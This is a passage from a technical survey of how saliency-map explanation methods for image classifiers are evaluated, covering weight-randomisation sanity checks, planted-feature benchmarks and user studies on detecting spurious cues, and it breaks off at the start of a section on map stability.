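If two saliency maps are zero at the same pixels and have independent, positive random values elsewhere, their expected Spearman rank correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. A simulation by Sundararajan and Taly also gave more than 0.8 when half the pixels were zero.

They then repeated the cascade on 50 digits. With signed values, the correlation fell to 0.0. With absolute values and only the non-black pixels, it dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. The pixel values alone explain the remaining correlation, because two random vectors multiplied by the same digit have an average correlation of 0.42.

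The signed maps of Integrated Gradients therefore pass the test, but the unsigned result is still the relevant one for a pipeline that delivers unsigned heatmaps. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels, though they concede that more work is needed to find out how viewers would interpret the difference. They also point out that the sum of the scores shrank towards zero as the weights became random, but rescaling each heatmap to full brightness hid this change.

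### Images on which the two maps should differ

A high similarity can also be correct. In an MNIST image the digit is the only object, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a random network may also respond mostly to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the similarity of two such maps gives no information about the method. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

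They put the argument in causal terms. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the tester uses, so it confounds the comparison between a trained and a random network. The remedy in causal inference is to condition on the confounder. For an image $x$, with $f_t$ a network trained on task $t$ and $f'$ a random network, the effect of the model on the map becomes

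$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(f_t, x) - E(f', x)\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x).$$

The sum runs over all tasks in which the image could occur, including artificial ones. The usual test contains only the term for the natural task.

Yona and Greenfeld built three kinds of task in which a trained network has to use something other than the whole visible object, and compared plain gradient maps with Guided Backpropagation maps. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability one half, and the network had to tell whether it was missing. In the second, an image of a digit could also contain a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In the third, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first of two groups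 of classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%.

Both methods passed on all of these tasks, although Guided Backpropagation had failed earlier. In the espresso example, the map from the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps from a random ResNet-18 and from a pretrained one without fine-tuning covered both photographs.

The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and it does not rebut all of the earlier case. Guided Backpropagation had failed when the upper layers were randomised, but Yona and Greenfeld used a network with entirely random weights instead of randomising only those layers. A network that has learned to disregard baboons may also have lost the filters that respond to them. The baboon would then disappear from the map even if the map were identical for "espresso" and "banana". Changing the target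 class within the fine-tuned network would have shown whether the map depended on the class.

Testers should still include images with a second object that should be irrelevant to the trained network's output, because high similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is then hard to attribute to the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude, more pessimistically, that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all, since both methods pass once the images are suitable.

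### Noise lowers the similarity

A low similarity has its own innocent-looking explanation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, proved that pure noise drives SSIM towards its minimum. In the formula for SSIM, the factor with the means never exceeds 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_a\mu_b| \le \mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2$. If the covariance is not negative, the other factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, and so

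$$|\mathrm{SSIM}| \le \frac{C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}.$$

If the variance in each window is 0.02 and $C_2 = 0.0009$ (invented numbers), the bound is 0.022. A program that draws every score at random and never runs the network would therefore pass the test almost perfectly.

The proof also applies to the obvious alternative similarity measures. Rank correlation is zero for unrelated maps, and the mean squared error between normalised maps is highest for unrelated maps if the covariance can't be negative. The test can't distinguish a good method that might produce such values because its map depends heavily on the weights from a poor one whose map is mostly noise. This matters most for gradient maps, since gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that their statistics resemble noise. When Binder and colleagues normalised the maps, the mean squared error for the gradient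 and for Integrated Gradients came close to 2, the value for two uncorrelated maps with an average score of zero. They regard this as a sign of noise.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, try to remove the noise before measuring the similarity. Their Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for "model parameter randomisation test") makes $N$ copies $x_i$ of the image, each with faint random noise, and averages the maps from each network before comparing them:

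$$q = \rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(f, x_i),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(\hat f, x_i)\Big).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the randomised network and $\rho$ is the similarity measure, for which Hedström and colleagues used SSIM. Noise that differs from copy to copy mostly cancels, leaving the pattern common to all copies. The results changed steeply up to about 50 copies and little after that, so they recommend $N = 50$.

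They also took more care with preprocessing. They kept the signs for methods such as Integrated Gradients and LRP, where the sign is meaningful, and took absolute values only for gradient maps and SmoothGrad. They divided each map by the square root of its mean squared score, as Binder and colleagues had proposed. Dividing by the maximum, which is more common, makes a map's scale depend on one extreme pixel.

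On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made the gradient-based methods look considerably worse, while the results for Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule barely changed, as expected from the noise theorem. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise accounts for only around a tenth of the gap.

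Averaging takes fifty times the computation and also changes the method being tested. A gradient map averaged over noisy copies is a SmoothGrad map, so the result no longer describes the plain gradient pipeline that a user may have. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be part of a method and that removing it can give an unrepresentative result.

### What survives when the top layers are random

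Binder and colleagues took up the subject because two kinds of test gave contradictory results. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation did worse in the weight randomisation test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But in an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scored patches and measures the fall in the class score, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat those three.

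Their explanation rests partly on the noise and partly on the order of the layers. A cascade from the top splits the network into learned lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$, so that $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the pixel cannot affect the output of $g$, whatever the weights of $g$ are. A faithful map must therefore give this pixel a low score both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps similar. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and computed LRP maps with five random seeds. Smooth areas such as the surface of a lake, skin and grass remained irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible.

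Large activations also tend to survive. Suppose that a unit with random weights receives input from a group of strong activations $X_L$ and a group of weak ones $X_S$, and that every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as any weak one. Given that the strong group contributes a positive amount, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is at most

$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{|X_S|/|X_L|}}\right).$$

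With 10 strong activations, 90 weak ones and $K = 10$ (invented numbers), this is about 9%. So regions where the learned layers respond strongly will usually dominate the map, even when everything above those layers is random. The theorem covers a single unit, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on the maps they observed.

Skip connections preserve even more information. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, so information can bypass a layer whose weights have been randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, and the LRP map hardly changed. They split the map by route and found that the part arriving through the skip connection was almost unchanged, while the weaker part from the randomised layer changed a great deal. The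 map should have stayed similar in this case, because the model's output did.

That defence applies to the version of the test that randomises one layer at a time. A cascade randomises the output layer first, and no connection bypasses that layer. Hedström and colleagues found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to chance once a single layer was randomised, whichever end they started from. The argument about $\phi$ still applies to a cascade, but it implies only that maps will have something in common. It is not a defence of a map that stays the same after the class scores have become meaningless.

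The occlusion results also don't show that Guided Backpropagation's maps are specific to the predicted class. In a photograph with one object, blurring the object lowers the score of almost any class the network might have predicted. A map that marks strongly activated regions can therefore do well on an occlusion test without containing anything specific to the class. Binder and colleagues don't treat occlusion as a perfect criterion either, because it produces images unlike those in the training data.

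One fix is to randomise the layers from the bottom up, which destroys the learned features first. When Hedström and colleagues tried this, SSIM fell faster and the maps of every method changed more, including those of Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation. But randomising the early layers can alter a map whether or not it depends on the layers that distinguish classes. To test for that dependence, a tester still has to randomise the class-distinguishing layers alone and accept that some similarity to the original map is legitimate.

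Binder and colleagues suggest two ways to allow for this similarity. The tester could compare only the pixels that the learned layers respond to, or subtract the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Both methods would have to be adapted to each architecture, whereas the original test works on any network.

### Comparing complexity before and after

Efficient MPRT, the second test that Hedström and colleagues propose, compares the map's complexity before and after all the weights are randomised. It does not use a similarity measure or randomise the layers one by one. The idea is that a random network spreads its probability over many classes, so a map that reflects the network should also become less structured.

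To measure complexity, the tester sorts the scores of a map into $B$ bins of a histogram and computes the entropy,

$$\xi = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative rise from the original map to the map of the randomised network,

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat M) - \xi(M)}{\xi(M)}.$$

Suppose that a map has 16 pixels and the histogram four bins (the numbers are invented). In the original map, 13 pixels have scores close to zero and fall into the first bin, and the other three bins hold one pixel each. The shares are 0.8125 and three times 0.0625, which gives an entropy of 0.689 with natural logarithms. After randomisation each bin holds four pixels, and the entropy is $\log 4 = 1.386$. The relative rise is

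$$\frac{1.386 - 0.689}{0.689} \approx 1.01,$$

so the complexity has roughly doubled. A value of 0 would mean no change, and a negative value would mean that the map became simpler.

The test needs only two maps per image. Unlike the original test, it doesn't favour random scores, because a map of pure noise already has high entropy before randomisation, so the relative rise is near zero. The user chooses the number of bins, and Hedström and colleagues used 100.

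However, a histogram doesn't record positions. If the bright region of a map moves from the dog to the sky with the same scores, the entropy stays the same and the test detects no change, although any similarity measure would show a large one. A low result therefore doesn't mean that two maps are alike. The underlying expectation is also debatable, since a map could depend on every weight and still be just as concentrated for a random network.

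Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on four tasks: ImageNet with VGG-16, ImageNet with ResNet-18, and MNIST and Fashion MNIST with a small network each. No method was best on all four. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, whereas it ranked below them in the original test. Random scores ranked lower than before, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below them by small margins. Every method's maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so all ten pass if passing only requires that the weights have some effect.

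Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the original test and its two revisions, Efficient MPRT and Smooth MPRT. A reliable test should give stable results when the images or weights change slightly and different results when they change drastically. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1 and computed it for four groups of methods on each of the four tasks. Efficient MPRT scored highest in nine of the 16 comparisons and Smooth MPRT in seven, but each scored below the original in four. All the scores lay between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were smaller than their standard deviations. Both revisions improve on the original on average, but neither is reliable enough to decide between two saliency methods.

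### A method whose maps barely change

These objections bear on a result for SplitLRP, a recent variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks with only non-negative weights. The rewriting uses the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$ and leaves the outputs unchanged. SplitLRP passes relevance back through the rewritten network, while SplitCAM, a companion method similar to Grad-CAM, combines activations with stabilised gradients.

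They replaced the weights of the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 with random numbers and compared the maps on 566 ImageNet photographs. The table gives some of their results, with 1 meaning identical maps. The layer listed is where they read off the map.

| Method | Edge directions | Rank correlation with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
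| SplitCAM, layer 12 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.202 |
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.446 |

SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order with a random classifier on top as with the trained one (rank correlation 1.0), while the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients was 0.1. SSIM alone would have been misleading, because by that measure SplitLRP depends more on the weights than Integrated Gradients does.

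None of the objections accounts for this result. Zimmermann and Loho kept the signs when they computed the rank correlation, and noise would have lowered the similarity. The learned convolutional layers were still in place, which justifies some resemblance, but they were also in place for Integrated Gradients, and VGG-16 has no skip connections that could have preserved the output. Because the photographs mostly show one main object, a reference value from pairs of unrelated maps would have been useful, but a focus on the same object would hardly determine the order of nearly all the pixels.

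Zimmermann and Loho report the insensitivity and attribute it to the non-negative weights, which make signals grow so large as they propagate backward that changes in the last layers hardly affect the relevance. The result resembles the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved for LRP rules that pass on only positive contributions.

We can infer that SplitLRP maps contain almost no information about what the last three layers do with the features they receive. These layers turn features into class scores, so the maps are unsuitable for explaining why VGG-16 chose one class over another. The test never changed the weights of the convolutional layers, so it gives no evidence that the maps are independent of those layers. The maps can still help to find objects. The highest-scored pixel of the layer-7 map fell on the object in 86% of the photographs, compared with 46% for random scores. The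 same maps also did about as well as the best Guided Backpropagation maps when Zimmermann and Loho removed the 20% of pixels with the highest scores and measured the fall in the class score. Binder and colleagues had described the same contradiction before SplitLRP existed.

The table also shows that ranking methods by similarity is risky, because the order depends on the similarity measure. The paper says that SplitCAM and its gradient-based relative SplitGrad have lower similarities than all the baselines, and presents this as evidence of an exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights. The similarities are indeed lower in SSIM. In rank correlation, however, several baselines are at about 0.1, lower than nearly all the new variants, and one SplitCAM configuration is at 0.73.

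### What to conclude from a result

A fail means that the maps can't be used to explain what the randomised layers contribute. Before accepting a fail, the tester should confirm that the model's output changed, repeat the comparison with positive and negative values treated as they will be in the maps users see, and try images on which a trained and a random network ought to give different maps. If the similarity remains far above that of unrelated maps, the maps are unsuitable for this use even if they do well in localisation or occlusion tests. They may still show where the early layers respond, and may still mark objects well.

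A pass shows at most that the weights affect the map. Random scores pass the original test, and so could a map that changes with the weights but marks the wrong pixels for both the trained and the randomised network. A pass is therefore no substitute for measuring faithfulness, and it shouldn't make a reader more confident that a highlighted region mattered to the prediction.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to compare methods that pass. For example, if a pass requires a rank correlation below 0.5, methods that score 0.10 and 0.30 both pass (invented numbers). The method at 0.10 may depend more closely on the weights, or its maps may simply be noisier. The remaining similarity at 0.30 may come from features that the random network still contains. Choosing between the two methods requires evidence from a different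 kind of test.

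## Testing maps on images where the decisive evidence is known

A tester who knows which part of an image decides a network's output can check whether a saliency map marks that part. Nobody knows this for ordinary photographs, but a tester can plant a feature in the training images, such as a hospital tag on all the X-rays of one class. If the network learns to recognise the class by the tag, a correct map has to mark the tag. This test can catch a map that marks the wrong pixels, which a weight randomisation test can miss.

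### Planting a feature and confirming that the network uses it

1. Collect images that do not contain the feature, and decide where it will go.
2. Weaken the evidence that the images already contain, so that no network can reach a high accuracy without the feature.
3. Add the feature to the images of one class, and record the area it can occupy.
4. Train the network and check that its accuracy is higher than the original evidence allows.
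5. Add the feature to test images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and count how often the prediction changes.
6. Compute the maps with a fixed pipeline and measure how much of the total score falls in the recorded area. Compare the result with random maps and with the maps of a network that does not use the feature.

Testers who skip steps 2, 4 and 5 risk mistaking the network's behavior for an error in the map. If other evidence predicts the label well enough, a network may ignore a planted feature that fully determines it. An accurate map then leaves the feature unmarked and looks wrong, while a method that highlights every conspicuous object seems accurate because it marks the feature.

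Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of test backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture, so they treated the background as the evidence a correct map should mark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it also reached a high accuracy on the animals alone, so a map that marked the dog could have been right.

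Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by reassigning the labels. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant the feature according to the new label. A network that uses only the original evidence has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$. On $N$ test images, the probability that such a network reaches an accuracy of $p$ or more by luck is at most

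$$\sum_{n=pN}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}.$$

At $r = 0.5$ the original evidence does not help predict the label. For 200 test images and an accuracy of 95%, the sum is below $10^{-43}$, so a network that does this well must be using the planted feature.

For step 5, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score. Let $j$ be the class that carries the feature, $\hat y(x)$ the network's prediction and $x^+$ the image after the feature has gone in. The score is

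$$\Pr\big[\hat y(x^+) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big],$$

the probability that adding the feature switches the prediction to class $j$. They call a network spurious if it scores above 0.85, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for every class and every feature tested. Networks in between are unsuitable for the test, because the correct answer is unclear.

The recorded area needs some thought too. Suppose that positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. The network may recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, and a map that marks this empty strip is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all the areas that any planted feature can occupy. With $F$ for this union, they measure

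$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|M_i|}{\sum_i |M_i|}.$$

A correct map of a near-perfect network at $r = 0.5$ should score close to 1, while a random map scores the share of the image that $F$ covers.

### Pasted objects and planted artefacts

BAM, a benchmark that Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built from 100,000 images, doesn't need to know exactly how important a feature is. It relies on knowing that the feature matters more to one network than to another. Yang and Kim pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, in every combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then confirmed by removal that the two used different parts of the image:

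| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The pasted object should score much higher in the object network's maps than in the scene network's. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks.

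A second experiment varied the object's importance in steps. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, pasting dogs into the images of one scene class for the first network, two for the second and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only that class contained dogs, but only from 95% to 93% when every class did. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely tracked its declining importance, whereas Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's outline for all ten networks.

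Other comparisons ranked the methods differently. A pasted object matters less to the scene network than the scenery it hides, so a saliency map should give that region a lower score with the object than without it. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did this most often, although the gradient had shown little contrast between the two networks. Yang and Kim also optimised a dog-shaped change to an image until adding it barely changed the network's outputs. Most of the other methods gave the region a much higher score with the dog than without it in over 80% of the images. This result is weaker evidence against them, because equal outputs do not prove that the network ignored the dog. The dog could have supported a class as strongly as the scenery it altered.

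Zhou and colleagues tested smaller and less obvious features. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, after reassigning labels at $r = 0.5$ and adding one of five artefacts to the positive class: a blurred periphery, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. The results come from the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, about 70% of the total.

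The five methods tested were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides segments of the image and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. None of the five consistently put nearly all of its score in the right area. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its score in an area that covered 40% of the image. This was clearly better than a random map, but almost a third of the score still fell on pixels that could not explain the accuracy. A target of exactly 1 is too strict for coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, which spill over any border, but the shortfall was far larger than such spillover would cause.

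The results also depended on the kind of artefact. The maps often marked a watermark that was present but missed the empty place where its absence led the network to predict the negative class. For most combinations of method and artefact, the share of the map's score in the right area rose little or irregularly during training, even as the network's accuracy came to depend on that area. Making the artefact more visible had a consistent effect only for SHAP on watermarks.

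In real data a spurious cue usually competes with genuine evidence. Zhou and colleagues imitated this by raising $r$ from 0.5 to 1. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the accuracy possible with a given set of features. The Shapley value of the planted features $F_M$, next to the original ones $F_O$, is

$$v(F_M) = \tfrac12\big[a(F_M) - a(\varnothing) + a(F_M \cup F_O) - a(F_O)\big].$$

For a perfect network, $a(F_M)$ and $a(F_M \cup F_O)$ are 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5 and $a(F_O)$ is at most $r$. The two Shapley values add up to 0.5, so the planted features should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the total, which is 0.7 at $r = 0.8$. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as expected, and the gradient's share stayed within the range on watermarked images. Neither method behaved as expected for the other artefacts, although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. Other definitions of importance would allow other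 shares, so the results at $r = 0.5$ are firmer.

### Grids with disconnected cells

Instead of persuading a network to use a feature, a tester can make it impossible for the network to use part of the image. The usual grid test joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measures what fraction of the positive scores for a class falls in its own cell,

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell } i} \max(0, M_p)}{\sum_{p} \max(0, M_p)}.$$

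A uniform map scores 0.25. However, if two of the cells contain different breeds of dog, features of one may raise the network's score for the other, and a map that marks both would be correct. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removes this ambiguity with a setting called DiFull, which passes each cell through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classification head, so no other cell can influence the score being explained. The upper left and lower right cells contain the same class, which reveals whether a method marks features of that class even when the output doesn't depend on them.

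Grad-CAM marked both copies because it averages the gradient over the whole feature map and uses that average as a single weight. In an invented example with four cells, the activation is 2 in the two cells containing the copies and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient is 1 in the upper left cell and 0 in the other three. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both copies a score of 0.5. Multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell gives them 2 and 0, which is correct. Layer-CAM, a variant that does not average the gradients, avoided this fault.

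Occlusion and gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly in DiFull, but they could hardly fail, since covering a disconnected cell doesn't change the output and the gradient there is zero. In the ordinary grid, gradient-based maps computed at the input layer were nearly as likely to place positive scores outside the right cell as inside it. RISE, whose random masks hide several cells at once, did poorly in both settings.

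Grad-CAM also has an easier task than a gradient map because it explains only the last part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at the same late layer, both methods localised about as well as Grad-CAM in the ordinary grid. Smoothing the input-layer maps of Integrated Gradients with a wide filter had a similar effect on VGG11. The same smoothing helped gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation. A later paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), also uses DiFull, the ordinary grid and a version that only partly disconnects the cells.

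DiFull can prove that a score falls on pixels that could not have affected the output. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show which pixels inside the permitted cell matter.

### Rendered scenes

When images are made with computer graphics, the tester knows the exact outline of every object. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, pairs rendered scenes of simple solids with questions such as what colour a certain cube is. The question determines which objects a map should mark, although a right answer does not prove that the network used only those objects. FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, renders imaginary birds whose class depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The tester can render the same bird without its beak, instead of covering the beak with a grey patch, and measure how far the class score falls. Comparing that fall with the map's score for the beak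 checks the map against the network's own behaviour.

Nishankar and colleagues list FunnyBirds as the only one of six earlier benchmarks to make a controlled comparison between convolutional networks and a vision transformer. BAM, DiFull and the bird-species experiments all used convolutional networks. The 2026 benchmarks by Nishankar and colleagues and by Cedro and Chlebus cover many more transformers, but they measure localisation against regions that people marked on real images, where the decisive evidence is not known.

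### Can people find a fault with the maps?

A map may mark a planted feature without helping anyone notice it. Adebayo and colleagues examined this in both their studies, which combine measurements of maps with experiments on people.

The 2020 study introduced four faults: the sky and bamboo backgrounds, wrong labels on 10% of the training images, accidentally reset weights, and test images from a different domain. For the backgrounds, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with a mask that gave all importance to the background. Most of the 15 methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, but two squared or variance-based variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. With a second mask, weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, every method scored at least 0.78. The first comparison is better evidence because the second partly measures the similarity between a method's own maps.

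The maps were little help in detecting wrong labels. For the same training image, maps from a network that had learned the correct label and a network that had learned the wrong one had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. With images from another domain, the result again depended heavily on the similarity measure. Gradient maps of clothing images from a network trained on clothing and a network trained on digits had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001, so they looked alike but ranked the pixels in unrelated ways.

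Fifty-four participants then played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the maps of one method, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings were:

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
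| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network with wrong training labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. The network with the spurious background was the harder case, and its ratings varied widely. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was no lower than the normal network's. Predictions of dog breeds may have been unusually easy to check, and Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely more on maps in a task they know nothing about.

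In the 2022 study, the user does not know which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They trained spurious and normal networks, checked both with the spurious score, and used SSIM to compare their saliency maps. To test whether the maps reveal a known cue, they compared the spurious network's map of an image containing the cue with a mask of the cue. To test for false alarms, they compared the two networks' maps of that image. For an unknown cue, they compared the two networks' maps of an image without the cue, since a user who suspects nothing may never look at an image that contains it.

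The maps could reveal a tag or stripes when the tester knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. They also sometimes marked a cue that the network did not use. On images without the cue, the maps of the network that relied on it and the normal network were too similar to reveal the fault conclusively. These maps may still be accurate, because a network that reacts to a tag may use ordinary evidence when there is no tag.

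The accompanying experiment had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. SmoothGrad maps did not help participants detect the fault, even with the warning. The only explanation that helped was a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user has named in advance, and it helped only when participants had been warned and the cue was visible.

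Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute part of this conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from a map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, where guessing gives 50%. It did well even on images without the cue, as long as they came from the class that usually had it. The maps therefore contained information about the fault that people do not readily see. But the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled maps for one cue, and a user who doesn't know the cue cannot train such a classifier.

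Cardozo and colleagues also report that heatmaps of pure noise have an SSIM of 0.965 with the mask, which would make the measure useless for this test. But Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM below 0.001 between two random images. Noise can score close to 1 only if the constants in the SSIM formula are large compared with the variance of the maps, so the two results probably differ because of scaling. Anyone who uses SSIM for such a test should also report the score of random maps under the same settings.

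### Scoring a map against a region drawn by people

Most localisation scores are computed on natural images in which a person has marked the object or the disease. The formulas are similar to those for planted features, but the marked region shows where a person sees the evidence. No intervention has confirmed that the network uses that region.

The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scored pixel falls in the marked region, and with large boxes many methods come close to its ceiling. The energy inside the mask $B$ takes the whole map into account:

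$$\mathrm{Energy} = \frac{\sum_{i\in B}\max(0, M_i)}{\sum_i \max(0, M_i)}.$$

Suppose that the positive scores in a map of nine pixels add up to 3.7, and the four pixels inside the mask contribute 2.5. The map's energy is 2.5/3.7 = 0.68, compared with 4/9 = 0.44 for a uniform map. The uniform map's energy equals the share of the image that the mask covers, which varies widely. In the images that Cedro and Chlebus used, the masks covered an average of 30% for pets but only 1.4% for collapsed lungs. An energy of 0.10 would therefore be worse than chance for the pets but about seven times chance for the lungs.

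An accurate map can score low if the network does not use the decisive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues cite an Inception v3 network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. An accurate map of this network would leave the fracture unmarked and score close to zero. To check whether a network uses the evidence, the tester can cover the region that contains it and run the network again, then cover a region of equal size elsewhere instead, as a control. If covering the evidence has no more effect than covering the control region, the network probably does not depend on the evidence, and the low score is not evidence against the map.

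The best-known comparison with human experts used chest X-rays. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) scored seven saliency methods against radiologists' outlines of diseases, and scored other radiologists' outlines the same way as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them localised the diseases significantly worse than the radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and complicated shapes, as one would expect from a map with so few cells. Grad-CAM also localised better when the network was more confident, so part of the gap may come from the network.

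The study gave good reason not to use these heatmaps to show doctors where a disease is. But it could not establish how much of the error came from the saliency methods, because nobody knew which pixels the networks had used. The same ambiguity affects the networks that Cedro and Chlebus found in 2026, which were accurate but had near-zero localisation.

### How far the results carry over to natural images

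Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM does not guarantee success on real images, but they argue that a method which fails an easy test is likely to fail a hard one. Their argument holds for faults with a known mechanism. For example, Grad-CAM averages its gradients on natural photographs just as it does on a grid, so it can mark a second dog that did not affect the output. DiFull cannot measure how often this happens in an ordinary network, which does not have separate heads for separate parts of the image.

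A pass carries over less well to real cues. A tag or a watermark is compact, has sharp edges and stays in a known area, so it is easy for a map to mark. Real cues may be diffuse, like the blur that the maps in the 2022 study often missed, or may have no location at all. According to *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), a planted feature should be strong enough for the network to learn verifiably but should still leave the images looking natural, and these requirements conflict. Results also depend on the network. Adding batch normalisation to VGG11 removed the benefit of smoothing, and Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers.

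Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the saliency method before anyone interprets the maps of the actual model. The developer trains a copy of the model on similar data, with a planted feature that the copy is certain to use, and checks whether the method marks that feature. The test is more informative the more closely the planted feature resembles the cue that the developer is worried about. For example, a hospital worried that its model relies on scanner type would learn more by planting a faint change of contrast or noise across the whole X-ray than a bright tag in the corner. A map would have no single region to mark for such a change, so the test might show that a saliency map is the wrong tool for detecting that fault.

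## Measuring how stable a map is

If two X-rays look identical and get the same diagnosis but different maps, a doctor cannot tell which region to examine. Before blaming the explanation method, a tester has to know what made the map move, because there are several possible causes:

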